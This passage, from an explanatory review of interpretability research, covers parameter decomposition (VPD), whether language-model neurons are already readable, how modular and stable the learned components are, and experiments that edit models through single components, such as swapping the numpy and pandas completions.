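Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim prefer to study the original weights because a learned decomposition might reflect its own objective rather than the model's computation. VPD, for instance, penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens, so it favours parts with narrow roles, which tend to be easier to label. The same concern applies more directly to Gentile and colleagues' bonus for similar phrases and to ROTATE's selection for directions with a few outstanding tokens.

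A preference for narrow parts can also lead to the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss an artificial network in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share their source or target neurons. The eight circuits in a group can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and only VPD's penalty on frequent use favours separating them. In this case the 64 separate circuits are both correct and easier to read.

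We know the answer for this network because someone designed it. In a trained language model, the objective was built to prefer a certain structure, so finding that structure isn't evidence that it is really there. The evidence has to come from predictions that had no influence on training, such as the effect of an edit chosen by its label. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* selected subcomponents by their labels and trained only those. Performance improved immediately after training switched to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Edits can also reveal that a label is incomplete.

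### Are the neurons readable already?

Much of the case for factorising weights depends on the claim that neurons are poor units of explanation. If most neurons have one clear role, a learned decomposition has to offer more than readability to be worthwhile. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used this result to build a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons.

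Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further in his essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. He had earlier helped establish the view that many neurons combine unrelated concepts. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

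Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, which are the two ends of its range. Counting readable poles makes the result look better than counting readable neurons would. If 90% of poles were readable, and one pole's readability didn't depend on the other's, both poles would be readable in only 81% of neurons. Some of those neurons would have a different function at each pole.

Cammarata thinks researchers often mistook a neuron's related meanings for unrelated ones. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours, which also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a language model, one neuron seemed to respond to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr"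 there too. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept and acquires related ones as it learns. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

These examples are a good reason not to give up on a neuron too soon, but they also show how much freedom a determined interpreter has. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the righteous feeling of finding that a bargain works better than an expensive alternative. A description this elaborate can connect many different texts after someone has seen them. The V-shape explanation is easier to test because it predicts which new images should activate the neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The 90% estimate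 would be much stronger if the descriptions behind it had passed similar tests on new text, with predictions written down in advance.

Hindustan Times also reports a new audit of GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata managed to interpret 1.7% of them. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error, at about four percentage points, is too small to explain the difference. But the tools have changed, and "one main meaning" may be an easier standard than the one he used in 2023. The jump from 1.7% to 90% that some people quoted is even less meaningful, because it also compares two different models. As thezvi points out, the figures are not directly comparable.

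IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Some of its examples still looked to him like neurons with several meanings. The disagreement is partly about words. A neuron for "diy" and "do it yourself" has one meaning if a meaning can be a family of related concepts, and at least two if each concept must have its own detector. The definition still matters in practice, because someone who edits a neuron to change one concept will also change the related concepts it covers.

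Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. Neurons act in combination, and it may be hard to guarantee that describing each one fully captures what they do together. The objection applies equally to learned components. A list of 9,972 accurate labels would not explain how the subcomponents interact to produce a prediction.

Cammarata found dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, to be roughly similar. This is in some tension with *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, which found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models were consistently less likely than those in dense models to combine several concepts. The difference grew as the models used a smaller share of their experts. The paper used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a given concept from only a few neurons.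 Both results could be right, since sparse probing starts with concepts and Cammarata's audit starts with neurons. The technical paper that might explain such differences had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK reported on Cammarata's essay.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's low rate for Pythia doesn't contradict Cammarata either. They tested single weights in a small model, and a neuron can have a clear role even if none of its incoming weights has one on its own. Cammarata also expects neurons in larger models to be narrower and easier to recognise. If he is right, the neurons of a 67-million-parameter model may be unusually hard to read, and VPD's success on that model would be weaker evidence of how useful it will be for large models.

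For MLPs, nobody has yet shown that learned components are more readable than neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues' intruder test doesn't include neurons, and neither Cammarata's audit nor the per-weight study includes VPD's subcomponents. Attention, by contrast, has no obvious equivalent of a neuron. If you rotate a head's value vectors and undo the rotation in its output matrix, the model computes exactly the same thing, so no single number in those vectors has a special role. VPD's labels for attention subcomponents, such as the one for forms of "to be", therefore describe parts that nobody could have found by reading neurons.

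## Whether the components are modular

A part with an accurate label can still be a poor module. "Modular" has at least four meanings in this field. It can mean that the network uses the part on few inputs, that deleting the part doesn't harm the network's performance on other inputs, that the part's effect doesn't depend on what other parts are doing, or that rerunning the method produces the same part again.

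A component can have one of these properties without the others. The SVD returns the same components every time, provided the singular values differ, but almost every input lies partly along every read direction, so nearly all the components are active nearly all the time. The query subcomponent that directs attention to recent tokens in the 67-million-parameter model has a clear function but is needed on almost every token. Two components that cancel each other may rarely be needed, but the effect of deleting one depends on whether the other is still there.

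Bushnaq and colleagues treat the first meaning, sparse use, as a precondition for their work, because a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input would have no separable parts to find. VPD's training directly rewards sparse use and harmless deletion but not independence or recurrence, so evidence on the last two is less likely to result from the training objective.

### Why narrow parts fail the ablation test

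Feature splitting can make sparse use look greater than it is, because each narrow part is active on fewer inputs.

Suppose that a layer leaves every vector in a plane unchanged, and that the only activations in this plane are the unit vectors $w_1$ to $w_5$ at the corners of a regular pentagon. Two parts can describe this map, and most inputs need both. But a method could also use five parts, $w_1w_1^\top$ to $w_5w_5^\top$. On the input $w_1$, the first part alone outputs exactly $w_1$. If the method always switched off the other four, it would count one necessary part per input instead of two, and would select the five-part version.

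VPD's masks can leave unneeded parts switched on. With all five parts on, the output is

$$\left(w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top + \dots + w_5w_5^\top\right)w_1 = 2.5\,w_1 ,$$

which is two and a half times too long. With only the first two on, it points 15 degrees away from $w_1$. The parts must also add up to the original weights, so a further part would have to subtract 1.5 times the input, and the masks can switch that part on or off too. The split version therefore fails. A transcoder doesn't face this test, because its inactive features stay off.

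### The same number of parts, but not the same parts

VPD had 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents however many were available, which fits this argument. (The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition uses a different definition of "alive".) Its fidelity and the number of subcomponents in use per token also changed little. The transcoders, by contrast, used almost all their features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

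Bushnaq and colleagues also matched parts between small and large runs, counting two parts as a match if their write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that features split as the transcoder grows. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But subcomponents with no match also count as unsplit, and reruns of VPD suggest that many had none.

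These reruns used five random seeds and were otherwise identical. For each part in one run, the researchers found the most similar part in another run and averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

| Parts compared between runs | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
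| Per-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read vectors multiplied by that of their write vectors, so whole subcomponents match less well than either vector does. A score of 0.28 is far above the untrained baseline but far below what finding the same parts again would give. The average doesn't show whether about a quarter of the subcomponents recur almost exactly and the rest don't, or whether most recur only roughly. The first case would be much better, because researchers could rely on the subcomponents that recur and ignore the others.

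The training objective seems to explain part of the instability. Training per-layer transcoders to preserve the final predictions instead of each MLP's output cuts their score by almost half. VPD's training also uses the final predictions, which constrain the hidden activations less than matching each MLP's output does.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much weight to give these scores. They think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and so no single set of true mechanisms to recover. This view is reasonable, and the SVD shows that parts can recur perfectly without being meaningful. But if the view is right, a label or an edit that works for one decomposition may have no counterpart in another of the same network.

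### Attention jobs that cross head boundaries

VPD's parts also don't match the attention heads that the model's designers built in. The query matrix in each layer serves all six heads. A query subcomponent has one read vector, which the heads share, and a write vector that divides into six pieces of 128 numbers, one for each head. VPD could have put all of a subcomponent's weight in one piece, but in layer 1 every query and key subcomponent has weight in more than one head, and most have some in every head.

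Having weight in several heads doesn't prove that a subcomponent does anything useful in all of them. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues expand the attention score into pairs of subcomponents. Let $x_t$ be the activation at the token that is looking back and $x_s$ the activation at an earlier token. The score in head $h$ is then

$$z^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c^\top x_t)\,\left(u_c^{h\top} R_\tau\, u_{c'}^{h}\right)(v_{c'}^\top x_s),$$

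where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The outer brackets measure how strongly the two tokens activate the pair. The middle bracket depends only on the weights and on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, which enters through a rotation $R_\tau$ that the model uses to encode position. Layer 1 has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so these contribute 720 terms to each head's score, and a researcher can remove any of them separately.

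For the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, the middle bracket is large at short distances in several heads. Removing this one term eliminates attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. The heads seem to copy mostly different information, perhaps because a single head can pass on only 128 numbers, but the evidence for this is weak.

The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and that the model needs on 16% of tokens. This pair is strongest at longer distances and makes most heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, which could help the model keep track of open brackets. The query subcomponent therefore takes part in two behaviours, depending on which key subcomponent it works with.

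Another pair of subcomponents detects "it" followed by a copula (a verb such as "is" or "seems" that links a subject to a description). The query subcomponent is strongly active on most copulas, but the model usually needs it only after "it", "there" or "here". Each term in the formula is a product, so even a very active query subcomponent adds nothing unless a suitable key subcomponent was active on an earlier token.

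Of the two suitable key subcomponents, one responds to "it" and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Their interactions with the query subcomponent are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere, so this function is spread across two heads rather than the whole layer. The evidence is interaction strengths and example texts, without an ablation like the one for attention to recent tokens.

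The detector is crude, since an "is" late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key subcomponents partly overlap in what they do. In a text containing "make it probable", for example, the "it" subcomponent detects the "it" but the other one does not.

### How the model chooses "her"

The 150 subcomponents used to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown" show how parts in different layers work together. To find them, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new causal importances for this one prediction, using both random masks and masks chosen to do damage. They let the damaging masks affect only subcomponents that were important somewhere in the prompt. Otherwise, with only one text, these masks could have exploited noise in thousands of inactive subcomponents.

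The researchers then estimated the strength of each connection by measuring how sensitive the later subcomponent's activation is to the earlier one's, and multiplying this by the earlier one's activation and importance. They blocked routes through other subcomponents so that each estimate includes only the direct effect.

Two routes contribute most to "her". One carries information from "princess" that the subject is female:

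1. The embedding of "princess" activates a subcomponent in each of the two MLP matrices of layer 0.
2. In layer 3, a value subcomponent reads the result. The key subcomponent that draws attention to "princess" is important on almost every token, so the model seems to use its general habit of copying from recent tokens rather than a search for gender.
3. An output subcomponent in layer 3 writes at the position of "lost" and raises the probability of "her".

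Deleting that output subcomponent from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".

The other route starts at "lost" and goes through the two MLP matrices of layer 2 to predict a pronoun. It depends on recognising verbs in context. In "I'd like to do something like this", the subcomponent in the first matrix is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second.

When the search used no damaging masks, it kept six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to these two routes. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but with a probability of only 0.275 under random masks. Adding random masks to the search gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents, but damaging masks still reduced the probability of "her" to almost zero.

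Results on a second prompt, "< u , v", suggest that damaging masks help show which subcomponents the original model relies on. Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the subcomponents of layer 1's attention output at the final position. In the original model, this lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the pruned circuit, the probability stayed near 1 after the same deletion when everything outside the circuit was switched off, but fell to 0.021 with damaging masks. Damaging masks lower probabilities even without the deletion, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, switching off everything outside the circuit wrongly suggested that the model could make this prediction without the deleted subcomponents.

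With only the circuit's 150 subcomponents switched on, the model gives "her" a probability of 1.000, much higher than the full model's 0.586. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original, so the circuit helps explain why the model favours "her" but not why it isn't more certain. Matching the model's full distribution at that position, which the method also allows, would be a better test. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain what most of the 150 subcomponents do.

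The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appear at the same positions in the "princess" circuit. These shared subcomponents include the verb route but not the route for female subjects. We would expect this from modular parts, since changing one noun replaces some of them and leaves many others in place.

The researchers suspect that the model predicts "his" by default and switches to "her" when something indicates a female subject. When they ran the "princess" prompt with only the six subcomponents from a small "prince" circuit, the model predicted "his". This is weak evidence because that circuit also fails under damaging masks. The original model's switch to "his" after a single deletion is more convincing.

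### Parts that depend on one another

Two parts act independently if the effect of deleting both equals the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. On the bracket prompt, deleting one MLP subcomponent in layer 3 lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, and deleting one in layer 2 lowers it to 0.243. If these effects added up in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, deleting both would give a probability of 0.048, and the measured value was 0.046. In this small test of one pair on one prompt, the two subcomponents therefore acted almost independently, even though the layer 2 subcomponent also feeds layer 3's MLP.

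Rank-one parts of a single matrix, such as SWD's units, are automatically independent, but only until the next nonlinearity. Suppose two units in the first MLP matrix each send 1 to a neuron that subtracts 1.5 and then applies a ReLU. Together they produce 0.5, but neither produces anything alone, so deleting either one removes the whole 0.5. Scores for single units therefore can't be added up. Yan and colleagues' GPT-2 tests on one matrix mostly avoid this problem because they use the second MLP matrix, which writes directly to the residual stream, but later layers can still combine the units' effects.

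To estimate how often VPD's subcomponents meet at the same neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply two overlaps:

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |u_{ic}|\,|u_{ic'}|}{\sum_i u_{ic}^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{\sum_t |g_{tc}a_{tc}|\,|g_{tc'}a_{tc'}|}{\sum_t (g_{tc}a_{tc})^2}.$$

The first fraction measures how much two subcomponents overlap in the neurons $i$ they write to. The second measures how much they overlap in the tokens $t$ on which they are important and strongly active. A subcomponent always scores 1 with itself, so a score far below 1 means $c'$ has little influence on how the neurons respond to $c$.

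In the first MLP matrix of layer 0, quite a few pairs of subcomponents have high interaction scores. Many of these pairs are within a group of related subcomponents, and others involve a small number of subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. Bushnaq and colleagues find this encouraging, because small groups and a few widely interacting subcomponents would be much easier to analyse than a matrix in which everything interacts. They also argue that training should discourage interactions between unrelated circuits, because such interactions would cause errors.

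The measure is crude, as the paper notes. It doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output. It can also exaggerate interactions, because the model's nonlinearity is nearly linear for large positive inputs. If two subcomponents both push a neuron far into that range, they get a high interaction score even though their combined effect is nearly the sum of their separate effects.

Some subcomponents may have more than one function. The layer 0 subcomponent that passes on the information that "princess" is female is active on women's names and on text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Unless these contexts have something in common that nobody has noticed, one rank-one matrix performs two functions, despite the penalty VPD uses to separate them. Deleting the subcomponent to remove the gender information could also damage the other function.

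### Connections that do nothing useful

Even perfectly readable parts can have misleading connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) examines this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It describes the model in terms of tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits, then multiplies the matrices between these units to get a "virtual weight" for each direct connection. The roughly 331 million virtual weights all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so they can't all take the values that would give the best predictions. Interference weights are the connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

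For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token raises the score of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

The study measures a weight's effectiveness and its helpfulness separately. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. For effectiveness, let $a$ be the weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ the model's predicted probabilities. Effectiveness is then

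$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

which approximates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.42 nats on that input. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the same weight scores only 0.0002. This is why the "utions" weight can be the largest from "IN" and still be about 1,000 times less effective than the best ones.

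Reading a network's connections by size is risky because helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. This is good evidence that most of the apparent connections hardly matter. But the remaining 15% amount to about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't remove all the harmful weights, although the most effective ones are overwhelmingly helpful.

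The study also found inputs that nearly cancel in a trained model. One feature activates strongly only on line breaks, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant value. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

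These connections are between transcoder features and other units, so the study doesn't show how much interference affects VPD's subcomponents. But the same problem can arise with the middle bracket in the attention formula, which can be large for two subcomponents that are never active in the same text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also examine the whole product on real prompts.

### Grouping subcomponents into larger components

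If several subcomponents always work together, it may be better to treat them as one module. Bushnaq and colleagues group them with an algorithm that looks for the shortest description of which parts the model needs. With $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which the model needs any part of group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The logarithm is the cost of naming the group, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of having to inspect larger groups. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and merges groups as long as this lowers the cost. Suppose that two subcomponents are important equally often, and that when one is important, the other is too in a fraction $q$ of cases. Merging them then pays if

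$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 6.6$, for example, the algorithm would merge pairs that overlap about half the time or more.

The grouping produced some sensible components that span layers. One consists of subcomponents that respond to opening angle brackets, including one in layer 1's value matrix and two in layer 2's. Many of the strong interactions in layer 0's MLP also fall within groups, so the grouping captures some of the dependence between parts. But groups recurred between runs only slightly more than single subcomponents did, with an average similarity of 0.32 compared with 0.28.

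Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents were readable without them. They also didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. The algorithm compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss circuits whose parts act at different positions. In an induction head, for example, the query and key subcomponents may never be important on the same token.

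## Editing a model through its components

If a component's label is right and the component is a separate module, changing the component should change one behaviour and leave the others alone. Editing is therefore useful in itself and also tests whether components are readable and modular. The simplest edits to a matrix $W = \sum_c u_cv_c^\top$ are the following.

| Edit | New matrix | Change in output on input $x$ |
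|---|---|---|
| Rescale component $c$ by $m$ | $W + (m-1)\,u_cv_c^\top$ | $(m-1)(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$ |
| Rewrite its write direction as $u'$ | $W + (u'-u_c)\,v_c^\top$ | $(v_c^\top x)(u'-u_c)$ |
| Keep only the components in a set $S$ | $\sum_{c\in S} u_cv_c^\top$ | $-\sum_{c\notin S}(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$ |

Multiplying a component by $m=0$ deletes it, and a negative $m$ reverses its effect. Rescaling a component or replacing its write direction doesn't change its read direction, so the output changes in proportion to the component's activation. If the activation is 4 on the intended inputs and 0.2 on others, the output on the others changes by 5% as much. VPD gives some protection against side effects because it trains the decomposition to keep the output nearly the same when a subcomponent that a token doesn't need is scaled by any factor between 0 and 1. This protection doesn't extend to $m=-5$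 or to a new write direction.

A good edit has to work on the intended prompt, carry over to other wordings, and leave similar cases alone. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score each of these. Suppose an edit should make a model place Paris in Italy, and let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of "Italy" before and after. Then

$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p'-p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{neighbourhood} = 1-\frac{|p'-p|}{0.5+|p-0.5|}.$$

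The rewrite score uses the original prompt, and a paraphrase score applies the same formula to other wordings. The neighbourhood score uses a similar subject whose answer should not change, such as Marseille. If the probability of "Italy" rises from 0.02 to 0.90 for Paris, the rewrite score is 0.90. If it also rises from 0.02 to 0.51 for Marseille, the neighbourhood score is only 0.5. Effects on unrelated text need a separate measure, usually KL divergence from the original model.

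### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

An edit that turns all emoticons into the surprised face ":o" should not change what follows a colon that introduces a list, so it has to act on something in the model that distinguishes the two uses. Bushnaq and colleagues found six VPD subcomponents that do this, all in the second MLP matrix of layer 2. They respond to the opening characters of emoticons but hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere.

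The researchers picked one of the six, kept its read vector, and replaced its write vector with

$$u' = -\alpha\,\frac{t_o}{\lVert t_o\rVert},$$

where $t_o$ is the unembedding vector of the token "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. The two negatives cancel, so the matrix adds a positive multiple of $t_o$ to the residual stream and raises the logit of "o".

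The edit had the intended effect. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon, and on general text wherever the subcomponent was not important. They compared the edit with low-rank LoRA additions to the same matrix. For a given probability of "o", LoRAs trained on ten examples disturbed the nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed general text more. LoRAs trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

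So a hand edit with no training examples can compete with LoRA only when examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent was active, so an emoticon the subcomponent missed would not count as a failure.

The edit mainly tests the read direction, because almost any component would raise the probability of "o" if its write vector were replaced with the unembedding vector of "o". The new write vector also passes through layer 3 before it reaches the output, which may cause some of the side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for a direction that still raises "o" but disturbs layer 3 less.

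### One number for German

In August 2026, a hackathon project at Goodfire tried to remove the same model's ability to use German while preserving its English. The researcher first trained only the scale factors of 16 subcomponents related to German. Most of their labels were about foreign languages in general, so the researcher then kept only one subcomponent, in layer 3's value matrix, whose label was about German alone, which left a single scale factor to train.

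Training raised the cross-entropy on German text from the European Parliament towards 10.83 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions on English. The table shows how many German tokens each method needed to reach that loss while adding less than 0.10 nats to the loss on English. It also shows the effect on other languages in runs with 2,048 German tokens.

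| Method | Numbers trained | German tokens needed | French and Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor | 1 | about 4 | largely spared | damaged |
| Rank-one LoRA, layer 3 value matrix | 1,536 | between 4 and 32 | heavily damaged | heavily damaged |
| Rank-one LoRA, all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 | usually damaged | usually damaged |
| Rank-four LoRA, all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | 32 | damaged, but less | damaged, but less |

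Training could bring performance on German down to chance by making the scale factor either negative, so that the subcomponent worked against German, or very large. The table refers to the negative solution, which did less harm elsewhere.

The researcher meant to protect everything except German but mistakenly asked for protection of English only. This left French and Spanish unprotected, and LoRA damaged both. Adjusting the subcomponent's scale factor could not damage French much, because the subcomponent had little to do with French. Restricting LoRA to the same matrix didn't give the same protection, so the benefit came from the subcomponent's particular directions and not just from knowing which matrix to edit.

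Italian was the exception. The researcher looked into why, and the subcomponent's activating examples suggested that it did not respond only to German. The label was good enough to choose a useful edit but too incomplete to predict all the edit's effects.

As the researcher acknowledges, the edit of 16 scale factors relied on more data than the four tokens. The decomposition and the labelling had already used a great deal of text, including German, and LoRA did not benefit from either. The model is also tiny and writes poorly in any language. When given more German text, LoRA matched the edit and eventually outperformed it.

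A model can retain knowledge of German even when its loss is at chance. It can score 10.83 nats by making confident errors on some tokens and predicting others fairly well. Here the knowledge is certainly still there, since setting the scale factor back to 1 completely restores the model's performance on German.

The project had no baseline that used activations. A commenter asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done just as well, since it too would have seen plenty of German and could have had labelled features. The researcher replied that a fair test would be hard to design. An autoencoder's directions describe activations, not weights, so they could determine one side of a rank-one LoRA but not the other. A constant steering vector would be simpler, but it would act on every text, with or without German. The researcher added that they had no experience with activation steering.

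This reply seems to overstate the difficulty. An autoencoder feature has its own activation, so one could multiply the feature's contribution by a single trained number and leave the model's behaviour unchanged on text where the feature is inactive. This would change activations rather than weights, but it would also train only one number. Until someone runs that comparison, the result is evidence that a well-chosen direction beats LoRA on very little data, but it doesn't show that the direction has to come from the weights.

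### A small push on one prompt

Yan and colleagues tried an edit with SWD on the prompt "The opposite of up is". They wanted GPT-2 small to favour "down" over "left" more strongly. They took the read vector $v$ of one bottleneck unit in layer 8's second MLP matrix and added

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,d\,v^\top$$

to the original weights, where $d$ is the direction from the unembedding vector of "left" to that of "down". They then chose $\alpha$ to give a specified shift on this prompt at the matrix's output.

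The largest shift tested, 3 logits, raised the final margin between the two words by only 0.216 logits. The later layers and the final normalisation presumably reduced the effect. The model already preferred "down" by 3.26 logits, or about 26 to 1, and the edit raised this to about 32 to 1, so it changed no answer. Side effects were tiny, with a mean KL divergence of $4.02\times10^{-5}$ nats on the final tokens of seven unrelated prompts, but the intended change was small too.

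For the same increase in margin, this edit had smaller side effects than an edit through a randomly chosen unit or a rank-four LoRA, although LoRA could produce larger increases. An edit that read along the prompt's own activation vector did better still.

The formula shows what these comparisons measure. If $x^*$ is the activation on the chosen prompt, any other input $x$ receives the fraction

$$\frac{v^\top x}{v^\top x^*}$$

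of the change. A good read vector therefore responds strongly to the chosen prompt and weakly to others. Yan and colleagues selected their unit partly for its strong response, after screening eight candidate prompts, whereas they drew the random unit from those with more ordinary responses. The selected unit should win such a comparison even if it isn't a real part of the model's computation. And the best read vector came from the prompt itself, with no need for a factorisation.

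### Decomposing only the part to be edited

A researcher who wants to change one behaviour may not need all 9,972 live subcomponents. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to parts of GPT-2 small using two sentences. However, this leaves the components unconstrained in every direction those sentences don't use, so editing one can have arbitrary effects on other text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this with targeted parameter decomposition, which trains on both the chosen text and general text. In each matrix, the remainder that the subcomponents leave out serves as a catch-all component. On the chosen text, an opponent can remove any amount of the catch-all, so the subcomponents must work without it. On general text, the catch-all is always fully present, and because it is exempt from the penalty on importance, mechanisms used only for general text end up there. The penalty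 still applies to the subcomponents on general text, which discourages them from interfering with how the model processes that text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the method to a 12-block model with 85 million non-embedding weights, using two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers almost always complete these with "np" and "pd". They found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line and some important for both. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one line removed that line's completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01 nats. Subcomponents trained on the two lines alone also reproduced the completions, but deleting any of them badly damaged the model's performance on other text.

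They then swapped the completions. Let $a_n$ be the activation of a numpy subcomponent on its own line, and $a_p$ that of a pandas subcomponent on its line. Exchanging the write vectors and correcting for the difference in activation gives

$$\frac{a_p}{a_n}\,u_pv_n^\top + \frac{a_n}{a_p}\,u_nv_p^\top .$$

On the numpy line, the first term now writes $a_pu_p$, which the pandas subcomponent used to write on the pandas line. Vigouroux and Sharkey made this edit for one pair in block 9's value matrix and one in its second MLP matrix. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1 nats, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons.

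This is the most persuasive component edit. Training had rewarded the decomposition for tolerating deletions, but not for tolerating swapped write vectors. The researchers also predicted the result and tried only these two pairs. As they acknowledge, though, short memorised sequences are an easy target.

They also used the method to keep only a chosen set of components. They decomposed the 67-million-parameter model on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. This gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 nats on every other language tested. Its default guess was "the" in English and "count" in Python. The failure on other languages is unsurprising, because the edit removed everything used only for them. The CSS result matters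 more, and it is imperfect. A divergence of 0.6 nats means that the edited model gave the tokens the original predicted only about 55% as much probability as the original did, as a geometric mean.

Deleting all 1,638 subcomponents to remove the model's ability to predict CSS would also harm its predictions on other text, because many of them matter for both. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for subcomponents that the model uses often on CSS and rarely on general text. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such subcomponents made the model's predictions worse on CSS and barely changed them on other languages.

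Decomposing a model on a narrow set of text can also merge parts that wider data would separate. If two subcomponents in the same matrix always have the same activations on the chosen text, a single rank-one matrix can replace both. On the two Python lines, targeted decomposition of the smaller model found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same lines. Editing a merged part may therefore change several mechanisms at once.

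### Why success is weak evidence

Work on editing facts shows why a model doesn't necessarily produce a behaviour through a particular component, even if changing that component changes the behaviour as predicted.

Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a method for finding where a model carries a fact. It adds noise to the input vectors for a subject such as "Paris" until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers. If the answer returns, those layers carried the information. For 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) completed correctly, they compared the tracing results with the success of ROME, an editing method that adds a rank-one matrix to one MLP layer.

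The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. These percentages should be read with some caution, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But across other editing methods and tasks, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

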